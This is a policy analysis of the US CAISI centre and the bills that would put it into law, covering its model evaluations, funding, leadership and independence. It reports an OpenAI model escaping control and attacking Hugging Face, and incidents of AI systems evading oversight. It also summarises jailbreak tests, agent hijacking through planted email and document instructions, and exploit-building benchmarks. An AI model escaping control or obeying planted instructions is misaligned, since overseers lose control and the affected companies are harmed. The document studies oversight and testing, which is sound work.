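On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, using 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said in the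 same release that "American AI dominates". The figures are useful to a company choosing a model regardless of that comment, and no statute would stop a commerce secretary from adding one like it.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published a more careful comparison, which covered the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with the three mathematics benchmarks combined into a range.

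| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Expert scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
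| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| Mathematics contests | 96–100 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–97 |
| CAISI's overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

To get the overall score, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with a hidden ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a hidden difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

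p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it, and the chance rises with ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five fields equally. It then scaled the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

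CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek reported that the model matched American models only about two months old. Both sets of results may be accurate, because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. CAISI was right to choose its benchmarks before it saw the results, since a developer that chooses afterwards can leave out tests on which its model did poorly.

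The eight-month figure is still a rough estimate. Most of the gap comes from hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, and the models are nearly level in mathematics. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. PortBench is secret, which keeps its answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the result. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. But that benchmark is multiple-choice, so the check could easily miss a fault in the software CAISI used to run the model as an agent, and agent tasks account for much of the gap.

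Another difficulty is that a gap measured in months depends on how fast American developers improve. If they speed up, a model that is 460 points behind is fewer months behind, although its disadvantage on any given task is the same.

The results on cost changed more than those on ability. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close enough in price and performance. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI published this even though Lutnick would not have wanted to hear it, which is modest evidence that its staff could still report unwelcome results in May.

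### GLM-5.2: a good hacker with uneven safeguards

CAISI assessed the security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as well as its abilities. CAISI dated the assessment 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST (2026), a month after the model became available for anyone to download.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

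One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. The ExploitBench row in this table shows the share of 16 signs of success that the model achieved, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. The other rows show the percentage of tasks solved or software checks passed.

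| Test | Anthropic Mythos Preview | Anthropic Opus 4.8 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 75.3 |

ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so it measures how well the model can exploit a known flaw but not how well it can find a new one. Finding new flaws may matter more to a skilled attacker.

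CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, though each could run to 300 turns. It seems to react more to stated bad intentions than to the work itself, and a real attacker has no reason to state them. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 gave more answers and more detail than the American models. CAISI did not grade whether those answers were correct, so the result shows that the model was willing to help but not that it was able to.

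GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI built a simulated office and tried 31 public attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. The second test used only one malicious task and one route of attack, so it is a weaker basis for ranking the models.

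CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without the extra filters that a commercial service might add, while the American models had theirs. The comparison is fair for a company that wants to run GLM-5.2 itself, but it may be unfair to Z.ai, whose own service might have such filters. The results may also understate the danger, because CAISI tested only what a user could do with prompts, and anyone who has the weights can retrain or edit the model to remove its refusals.

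Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the same two Chinese models in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their hacking abilities four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.2 is within the newer range. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measurements aren't completely independent because CAISI ran its tests with software that UK AISI built.

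CAISI changed its tests between its May and July reports, so the drop in its estimate of China's overall lag from eight months to six does not mean that the lag shrank. The July results don't include the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models also depend partly on its agreements with American companies. To measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI tested them with some of their safeguards switched off, which only the developers could have arranged. If Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew, CAISI could still test a Chinese model but would have a poorer standard to compare it with. S. 3952 would not give CAISI any right to versions with safeguards switched off.

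CAISI published an assessment of the next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai had released the model on 14 August, so the public again waited about a month for the assessment. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the most CAISI can do is warn users and defenders sooner. More staff would probably help with that, but a statute alone would not.

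### Guidance on testing and on agents that go wrong

Small choices in how a test is run, such as how much text a model may produce before the tester stops it, can change a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI announced a draft guide on such choices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers tests of language models and agents and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST also lists a CAISI paper on the statistics of AI evaluations and an initiative to help AI agents work securely and with one another.

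The most timely guidance came in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), CAISI and the two security agencies recommend ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents:

- prepare technical controls, and train staff to respond;
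- watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works;
- keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity;
- verify that containment holds before restarting the agent;
- tell the people affected, the government and the public.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. This would include an agent that leaves its test network to attack a real company, but not one that an outsider has hijacked, because the outsider gave it instructions. Companies need to prepare for both, but the distinction is useful because the causes differ. Better email filtering may stop a hijacking but would do little about a model that breaks out by itself.

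All ten practices are voluntary, so a company that kept an incident from the government would not break any CAISI rule. S. 3952 would not change this. Cantwell's April 2024 version of the bill called for guidelines on tracking harmful incidents, but the Senate committee removed that provision. CAISI has now helped write guidance on much the same subject without waiting for Congress.

NIST's cybersecurity program is working on incidents too. More than 400 people attended its workshop in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) proposes updating the agency's general guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the companies that deploy models, and users.

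### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. CAISI received the full amount, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed flat while the models it tests became much more capable.

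That money pays for a small staff. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, as assumed earlier for laboratory tests, $10 million would cover 20 people for a year and leave nothing for computing. CAISI received roughly $26 million from October 2023 to early May 2026. Even if it had spent all of that on its 40 evaluations, it would have spent an average of about $650,000 on each.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said AI testing experts could easily earn more at private companies, and that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government. House members from both parties also want to increase its funding.

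The Software & Information Industry Association somewhat overstates the funding gap when it says Britain's institute has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million a year, rather than the $100 million implied by the association's claim. The staff gap could well still be tenfold, because technical experts are generally paid less in Britain, so the same money hires more of them.

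The British government also set up its institute in 2023 without passing a law, yet gave it far more money, so CAISI's lack of a statute does not explain this funding gap. Congress could give CAISI much more in its next spending bill, whether or not S. 3952 passes.

### Two directors gone in a few months

In April 2026, the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. Chris Fall had replaced him by early May. According to the Associated Press, Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been CAISI's acting director since.

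An acting director who also runs a large agency has little time for a small office. The vacancy may also make it harder to recruit experts, who would want to know who they will work for. A statute could help by creating the director's post, giving it a fixed term and limiting the grounds for dismissal. S. 3952 does none of this and gives the duties to NIST's director, so the present arrangement would comply with it.

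### A testing framework that nobody outside could read

In August, the White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. The framework probably builds on a classified process, ordered by Trump in June, for measuring models' hacking abilities.

There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it has seen, and the details of a hacking test might help attackers. But the general terms, such as which companies take part and what happens when a model fails, do not seem to need such secrecy. Unless those terms are public, outsiders cannot judge whether the framework requires much of developers or whether it leaves CAISI with a real role.

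The White House chose to keep the framework secret, and that choice had nothing to do with CAISI's legal status. S. 3952 would not require the White House to publish it.

Trump then reached a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies on 29 September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises. CAISI would be an obvious candidate because it already tests several of the companies' models. But it would need access to the companies' internal records as well as their models, and neither current law nor the bill gives it a right to either.

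### Has CAISI lost its independence?

The Associated Press said on 8 November that CAISI was reporting informally to a White House office. Its story relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that CAISI's findings could be softened to please the technology industry, or that politics could affect decisions on subjects such as biological weapons. Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

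The critics have the stronger case. An evaluation is useful only if people believe the evaluator would have published the opposite result. White House attention could help CAISI get funding, but Congress decides its budget, and members of both parties already want to raise it.

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. This is too strong as a description of all CAISI's work, since it published the GLM-5.3 assessment in September and the incident practices in October. On 24 November, after the story appeared, CAISI released draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

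The complaint has some merit, though. In early December, the latest model evaluation on NIST's list of CAISI's releases was still the one from September. Most of CAISI's recent reports on individual models have also been about Chinese models, and such reports are the least likely to offend American companies. CAISI offers much less to an American customer who wants to know how safe an American model is.

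The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure American leadership. The statement did not confirm or deny that CAISI's staff report to the White House, and it did not explain the gap in publication.

The lack of a statute made the informal reporting easier, because no law says whom CAISI's officials answer to. S. 3952 would help a little by placing the center in NIST and limiting who can see companies' confidential material. But NIST is part of the executive branch, and the bill would not bar the White House from asking CAISI's staff for briefings or commenting on a draft. To protect the findings, Congress would need to add a more specific rule, such as a duty to publish evaluations by a deadline,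 with exceptions for classified and confidential material. The silence about American models has more to do with the developers' confidentiality and the administration's priorities, and a law that only established the office would not change either.

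## Who supports and who opposes the bill, and do their arguments hold?

Eight organizations endorsed S. 3952 when the senators introduced it. Some represent technology companies, and two campaign for AI safety. Those two have since asked Congress for binding rules that the bill does not contain. Much of the case against the bill consists of arguments about the 2024 version or about AI policy in general.

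The sponsors' case is mostly about competition. In the Senate Commerce Committee's release, Cantwell said that voluntary standards, assessment tools and testing would keep the United States ahead in AI "for decades to come". Young said he wants AI to reflect American values and support American innovation. Safety comes up once, when Cantwell says she hopes the programs will help people use AI "in a safe and secure manner".

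At a hearing in September 2025, Cantwell said that standards help companies compete, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026). She called standards "a way for the industry to move fast" and wanted a "tech-NATO" of allies that adopt American technology and shut out less secure suppliers. The argument is plausible, since a company that sells AI to hospitals in five countries would rather pass one accepted test than five different ones. But the benefit depends on foreign governments accepting an American test, and the bill can only tell officials to try to persuade them.

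### Eight endorsements and several different hopes

| Organization | What it praised | What the bill provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) | New authority for CAISI, which has far less money than its British counterpart | New duties but no money |
| TechNet, a trade association | Infrastructure, talent and a policy framework for AI | Testbeds, and a list of priority occupations for AI training |
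| Business Software Alliance | Trust that speeds up the adoption of AI, and government-led evaluation standards | Voluntary standards that companies help write |
| Center for Data Innovation | Public data and voluntary standards | A list of 20 priority datasets, which agencies may or may not improve |
| Foundation for American Innovation | A federal capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI | Assessment of AI systems as part of one function out of 17 |
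| SeedAI | Institutions whose value will "compound over decades" | A permanent center, but testbeds that end after seven years |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Partnerships, NIST-led standards and testbeds | All three, without binding rules |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | Models that people can trust, and a "clear line" against foreign adversaries | Voluntary testing, and a narrow definition of foreign control |

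Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, said the bill gets the federal role in AI policy "exactly right". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, urged Congress to pass it and then follow it with a law on AI's effects on workers and families.

Some supporters' descriptions of the bill differ slightly from its text. The Business Software Alliance praised "US-government-led" evaluation standards, but section 111 supports international standards that companies take the lead in developing. Steinhauser said the consortium would work on "AI safety best practices", but the word "safety" does not appear in section 101. ARI's president, Brad Carson, talked about staying ahead in "the global AI race" and did not mention safety.

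The bill's supporters can hope for different things from it because it leaves so much to NIST's director. This makes the bill easier to pass, but they would still have to fight over CAISI's priorities afterwards.

The sponsors chose which endorsements to publish, so the statements are weak evidence that the bill is good, though better evidence of who is unlikely to fight it. SIIA comes closest to criticism when it complains about CAISI's resources. Its longer statement in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) also ties the bill to "promoting trusted U.S. AI tech abroad", which suggests its members hope a better-known CAISI will help them promote their products in other countries.

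### Is voluntary testing too weak?

On 16 September 2026, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI joined 18 other organizations in a letter to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards and for compulsory, independent audits of advanced models. They argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight.

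The letter does not mention S. 3952, and signing it was consistent with endorsing the bill, because a group can support a modest law and still want a stronger one. But the letter leaves little doubt that two of the bill's eight endorsers consider voluntary testing insufficient. The Future of Life Institute, which had criticized the voluntary tests in the 2024 version of the bill and also signed the letter, took the same view.

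Cantwell, one of the bill's lead sponsors, has also moved toward the view that its approach is not enough on its own. The principles she published in October would bar developers from releasing the most dangerous kinds of model until an independent audit confirmed that the models met NIST's standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. An aide told Roll Call that the penalties were still undecided but could be civil or criminal.

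The usual reply is that weak measures now are better than strong ones that may never come. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a post about AI preparedness in general, recommends light-touch, low-cost government measures because comprehensive legislation "may be years away". This argument is a good defense of voluntary testing but a weaker one of S. 3952, because CAISI already does voluntary testing without the bill.

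A better reply is that binding rules would need an office like CAISI. For example, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal law covering developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework that meets minimum federal standards, and government examiners would check both the framework and whether the company follows it. Officials could halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours but would have to go to court to extend the order.

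Under this plan, CAISI would supply technical analysis for updating the standards and help replace the computing threshold with a definition based on what models can do, but it would not be the regulator. Both tasks require tests that give consistent results, and building expertise in such testing from nothing would take years. Writing CAISI into law now would make that expertise somewhat more likely to exist when Congress wants it.

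The objection is correct about the bill's limits, but those limits are a weak reason to vote against the bill. Advocates of binding rules would have more to worry about if senators passed S. 3952 and declared the problem solved, or combined it with a ban on state AI laws. The September letter warns against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. S. 3952 as written does not override any state law, so those groups would lose nothing if it passed unless someone added a clause that did.

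### No money and seventeen functions

The complaint that CAISI lacks money comes mainly from its supporters. SIIA called the office under-resourced in its statement endorsing the bill, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Roll Call reported in June that a competing House bill would authorize funding.

A defender of S. 3952 can answer that keeping an office open and paying for it are separate problems, and that a law can solve the first without new funding. That answer is fair but incomplete. A bill that adds duties without money could leave CAISI with less time for testing than it has now, so it matters how much work the bill would actually require.

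The bill's compulsory, scheduled duties would take little staff time. Each year CAISI would hold four consultations with the consortium and two meetings with agencies and companies, and send one report to Congress. If each takes three people two weeks, the total is 42 weeks of work, or about one employee's year. CAISI's budget could pay for at most 20 specialists at the cost assumed earlier, so these duties would use about 5 percent of its staff.

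The 17 functions are harder to judge, because the bill sets no minimum amount of work for most of them. None of the eight endorsements discusses whether a small office could carry out all of them. But the bill directs the center to work with NIST's other laboratories, so NIST's materials scientists could take on much of the work on scientific data quality, and its computer scientists could help with detecting synthetic content.

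The long list of functions probably wouldn't overwhelm CAISI. The bigger danger is that each function has supporters, and a committee chair who cares about fraud or job training can ask why CAISI has done nothing about it. A director with 20 people might then produce a thin report on each subject to keep everyone happy. The senators could prevent this by saying which functions come first, and testing for dangerous capabilities should be near the top.

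### Could testing grow into regulation?

Ted Cruz attacked the 2024 bill because he feared that NIST's guidance would lead to regulation. Other Republicans have similar worries about broader AI policy. At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina said many had feared that Biden's executive order was an "over-regulatory, European styled approach". Cruz praised Trump's AI Action Plan for the idea that government should "enable, not inhibit" AI. Neither senator was discussing S. 3952, which did not yet exist.

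State laws and court rulings, like purchasing contracts and agency rules, can make a voluntary standard hard to refuse. A state legislature could copy CAISI's test into a law, and a court hearing a negligence case could treat CAISI's guidance as evidence of what a careful developer does. The bill's clause against new enforcement authority doesn't prevent any of this.

Cantwell's October principles also give the critics some support. She wants NIST, which would write voluntary standards under her bill, to write enforceable ones for the most advanced models. But that would require a second act of Congress, and senators who oppose mandatory standards could vote against it.

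Recent events weaken the fear that CAISI would be the source of heavy regulation. In June 2026 a Commerce Department export control directive in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to the Ukrainian-language news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

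The government took that action without S. 3952, under powers unrelated to NIST's standards. A published test might have helped a company in Anthropic's position, which could have shown that its model passed or argued that the test was wrong. But the bill would not require the Commerce Department to use CAISI's tests before it acts. Someone who dislikes arbitrary regulation should want that requirement added.

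Cruz, who once called CAISI's predecessor "radical", seems less hostile to outside testing than he was in 2024. According to Roll Call, he said in the fall of 2026 that he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, and that a federal standard would need to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He did not go as far as endorsing CAISI.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) shares the concern about state laws and argues that a federal AI framework must be a "unifying, preemptive statute". He was writing about Cantwell's principles, and his argument applies poorly to S. 3952, which puts no obligations on companies and so adds no rules to the patchwork of state laws. If several states adopted CAISI's test methods, the bill might make their laws a little more alike.

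### Would it favor large companies?

Large developers have reasons to like CAISI. OpenAI asks for more support for the office, and its *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for "durable institutions" and independent oversight. A cynic would say that a company with hundreds of safety staff can afford tests that a startup cannot, and that a favorable federal evaluation is good advertising.

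The danger is much greater under a licensing system, in which a small company that cannot afford the test cannot sell its product. S. 3952 does not require licenses, and several of its provisions would help smaller companies. The testbed program would have to offer voluntary tests to every seller of foundation models, whereas CAISI's announced agreements are with five large developers. The program would also have to look for cheaper tests, and the Government Accountability Office would have to examine how voluntary standards affect small companies' ability to compete.

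Large companies could more plausibly gain influence through the consortium, because they can spare employees to attend its meetings. A startup with ten engineers probably can't send one to Washington every quarter.

### Should someone else do the testing?

Several proposals would have private or independent bodies test AI. Сизов reports that in July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an independent standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

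Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a more detailed plan in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Under their plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Assigning auditors matters because a developer that picks its own can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

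There are probably not enough qualified private auditors. ARI, which would like to use them eventually, says no healthy market for them exists today. Under its plan, the government would do all the examinations at first, then add private auditors in the subjects where they prove capable. The government would always keep a share of the examinations so that its staff stay able to check the auditors' work.

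The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a developer's proposal, points out that there are only about five leading AI developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. This seems right for so few companies, but less so if fifty were building such models, because a small government office couldn't keep up.

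Independent auditors and CAISI can also divide the work. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether AI helps with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while private testers might be good at finding agents that deceive their operators or escape from a test. S. 3952 allows this division. Its testbed program aims in part to "encourage development of a third-party ecosystem" (U.S. Senate), and CAISI would check whether existing test methods work, which would help private testers choose among them.

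The main argument for the Department of Energy is that its national laboratories have supercomputers, weapons experts and more freedom to set pay. ARI mentions a national laboratory as one possible home for federal examiners, partly because of its special hiring and pay authorities. But ARI also lists an arrangement led by the Commerce Department, and it is discussing examiners for a future regulatory system, not whether to move CAISI.

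NIST is better placed than the Department of Energy to develop test methods, because other people have to trust and repeat the methods. Much of the department's best work on AI risk is secret, and the department also promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. It is sensible for the bill to have NIST develop methods and the laboratories help with specialized tests. This division would work much better if the senators also fixed the confidentiality rule that seems to prevent laboratory staff from accessing the models.

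### Would a statute protect CAISI from politics?

CAISI is part of NIST, whose director answers to the commerce secretary, and S. 3952 would keep that chain of command. The office is therefore not legally independent, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The table shows how the bill would affect things that a president or secretary might want to do to the office.

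| Action | Would S. 3952 forbid it? |
| --- | --- |
| Abolish the center | Yes |
| Move it to another department | Yes, because it must be "within the Institute" |
| Change its legal name | Yes |
| Drop most of its testing and concentrate on other listed functions | No |
| Dismiss its head after a few days | No |
| Leave it without a permanent head | No |
| Require its staff to brief the White House | No, though they could not share content that companies mark as confidential |
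| Delay, soften or withhold an evaluation | No |
| Give the most important tests to another agency | No |
| Ask Congress to cut its budget to zero | No |

A statute would make it illegal for an administration to abolish CAISI, but an administration could still do it. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development and moved what remained into the State Department, although a 1998 law provided for the agency. To challenge a similar closure of CAISI, someone with the right to sue would have to go to court, or Congress would have to object. By then the staff might have left, since CAISI's specialists could find other jobs quickly.

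Still, legal protection has some value, because most secretaries would probably leave the office alone rather than break the law.

The bill does much less about the kinds of pressure CAISI has experienced in 2026, and it would not have prevented the departures of two directors. Сизов, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials pushed out Collin Burns, who was director for only days in April, because he had worked for Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall's reasons are not public.

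An administration can also leave CAISI intact but give its most important work to other bodies. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the response to cybersecurity flaws, and named the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security among the participants, but not CAISI. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. S. 3952 would not give CAISI a seat on such bodies or require them to wait for its results.

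Some political control is legitimate. Voters elect a president partly to set priorities, and a president who thinks Chinese models are the main danger may reasonably tell CAISI to test those first. But changing a test result because it embarrasses an American company is not legitimate, because the result is then no longer a measurement. Siegel Singh told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in this field. S. 3952 would not require anyone to hire such experts or to let them publish their findings.

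Congress could try to protect CAISI's head from dismissal, but that has become harder. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral, technical oversight by independent federal agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which matters little for CAISI because it makes no rules. *Slaughter* matters more because it concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

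The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed Congress to protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal, so a rule protecting CAISI's head might survive. But it would achieve little under the present bill, because section 101 gives the duties to NIST's director, whom the president could still dismiss. Congress would also have to give some duties directly to CAISI's head.

A duty to publish evaluations by a deadline would probably be more durable than job protection, because it applies to whoever holds the post. An administration could still write a bland report, but the public would be able to see if it stopped reporting. The sponsors could add one sentence requiring the bill's annual report on the consortium to include CAISI's evaluations and to be made public.

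## Which other bills would put CAISI into law, and could any of them pass?

H.R. 9363, a House bill that would also put CAISI into law, has advanced further than S. 3952. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, while the latest recorded action on S. 3952 is the Senate's 19 March order to reprint it. Two other House proposals would codify CAISI, and several more would require AI testing or audits. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a CAISI provision has the best chance of passing before then as part of a larger bill.

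### H.R. 9363 would require CAISI to test models

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with four cosponsors, including Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days to establish the center in NIST and three months to appoint its director.

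Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of 16 June, which the committee later amended, the director would have to:

- set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- evaluate the most advanced AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries;
- evaluate and improve defenses against attacks such as jailbreaks and tampering with a model;
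- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and publish them;
- compare the abilities of American and adversary systems.

Developers could still refuse to take part. But a director who stopped evaluating advanced models altogether would be breaking the law, whereas under S. 3952 the director could comply by carrying out other functions on the list.

The bill calls the most advanced models "covered frontier systems" and gives the director 180 days to define the term based on the models' capabilities. The director could update the definition at any time, which is useful because a fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

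H.R. 9363 would also give CAISI's director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, presumably including the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. The director could send assessments to the National Security Council without going through NIST or the Secretary of Commerce. S. 3952 has neither provision.

H.R. 9363 also has better confidentiality rules. S. 3952 allows only the company and CAISI to access content that the company marks as confidential, so it is unclear whether CAISI could warn other agencies about a dangerous model. H.R. 9363 exempts developers' information from public records requests and bars CAISI from publishing it without consent, but it does not stop CAISI from sharing it within the government. Under that bill, CAISI could tell the National Security Agency if a test showed that a new model could break into well-defended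 networks.

However, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activity. An agency could prepare its own defenses after such a warning, but it might be unable to use the developer's material as grounds for restricting the model.

The bill does less for CAISI's independence. The director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and could choose whether to publish an evaluation. The Secretary of Commerce could study moving the center out of NIST or making it a separate agency within the department, but the bill would not authorize either change.

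H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI received in 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The whole section would expire five years after enactment, before the authorized funding period ends. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, CAISI's legal basis would end in January 2032, with more than half of that fiscal year left.

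### What the House committee added, and what it put off

The House Science Committee says it adopted three substantive amendments by voice vote. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added the development of standards for AI agents. Foushee added research on explainability and interpretability. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems work to improve AI.

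Whitesides's amendment could give the government earlier warning than tests of finished models would. If AI systems started doing most of a developer's research, its models might improve much faster than past trends suggest. The best evidence of that shift would be in the developer's internal records, but the bill gives CAISI no right to see them.

Obernolte offered two amendments that were more ambitious, then withdrew both. One would have raised the authorization to $100 million a year. The other would have removed the 15-person limit on technical experts the center could hire outside ordinary civil service rules. Roll Call reported that he called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. Babin also wanted more money, but he did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill", probably because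 he was worried about losing votes in the full House.

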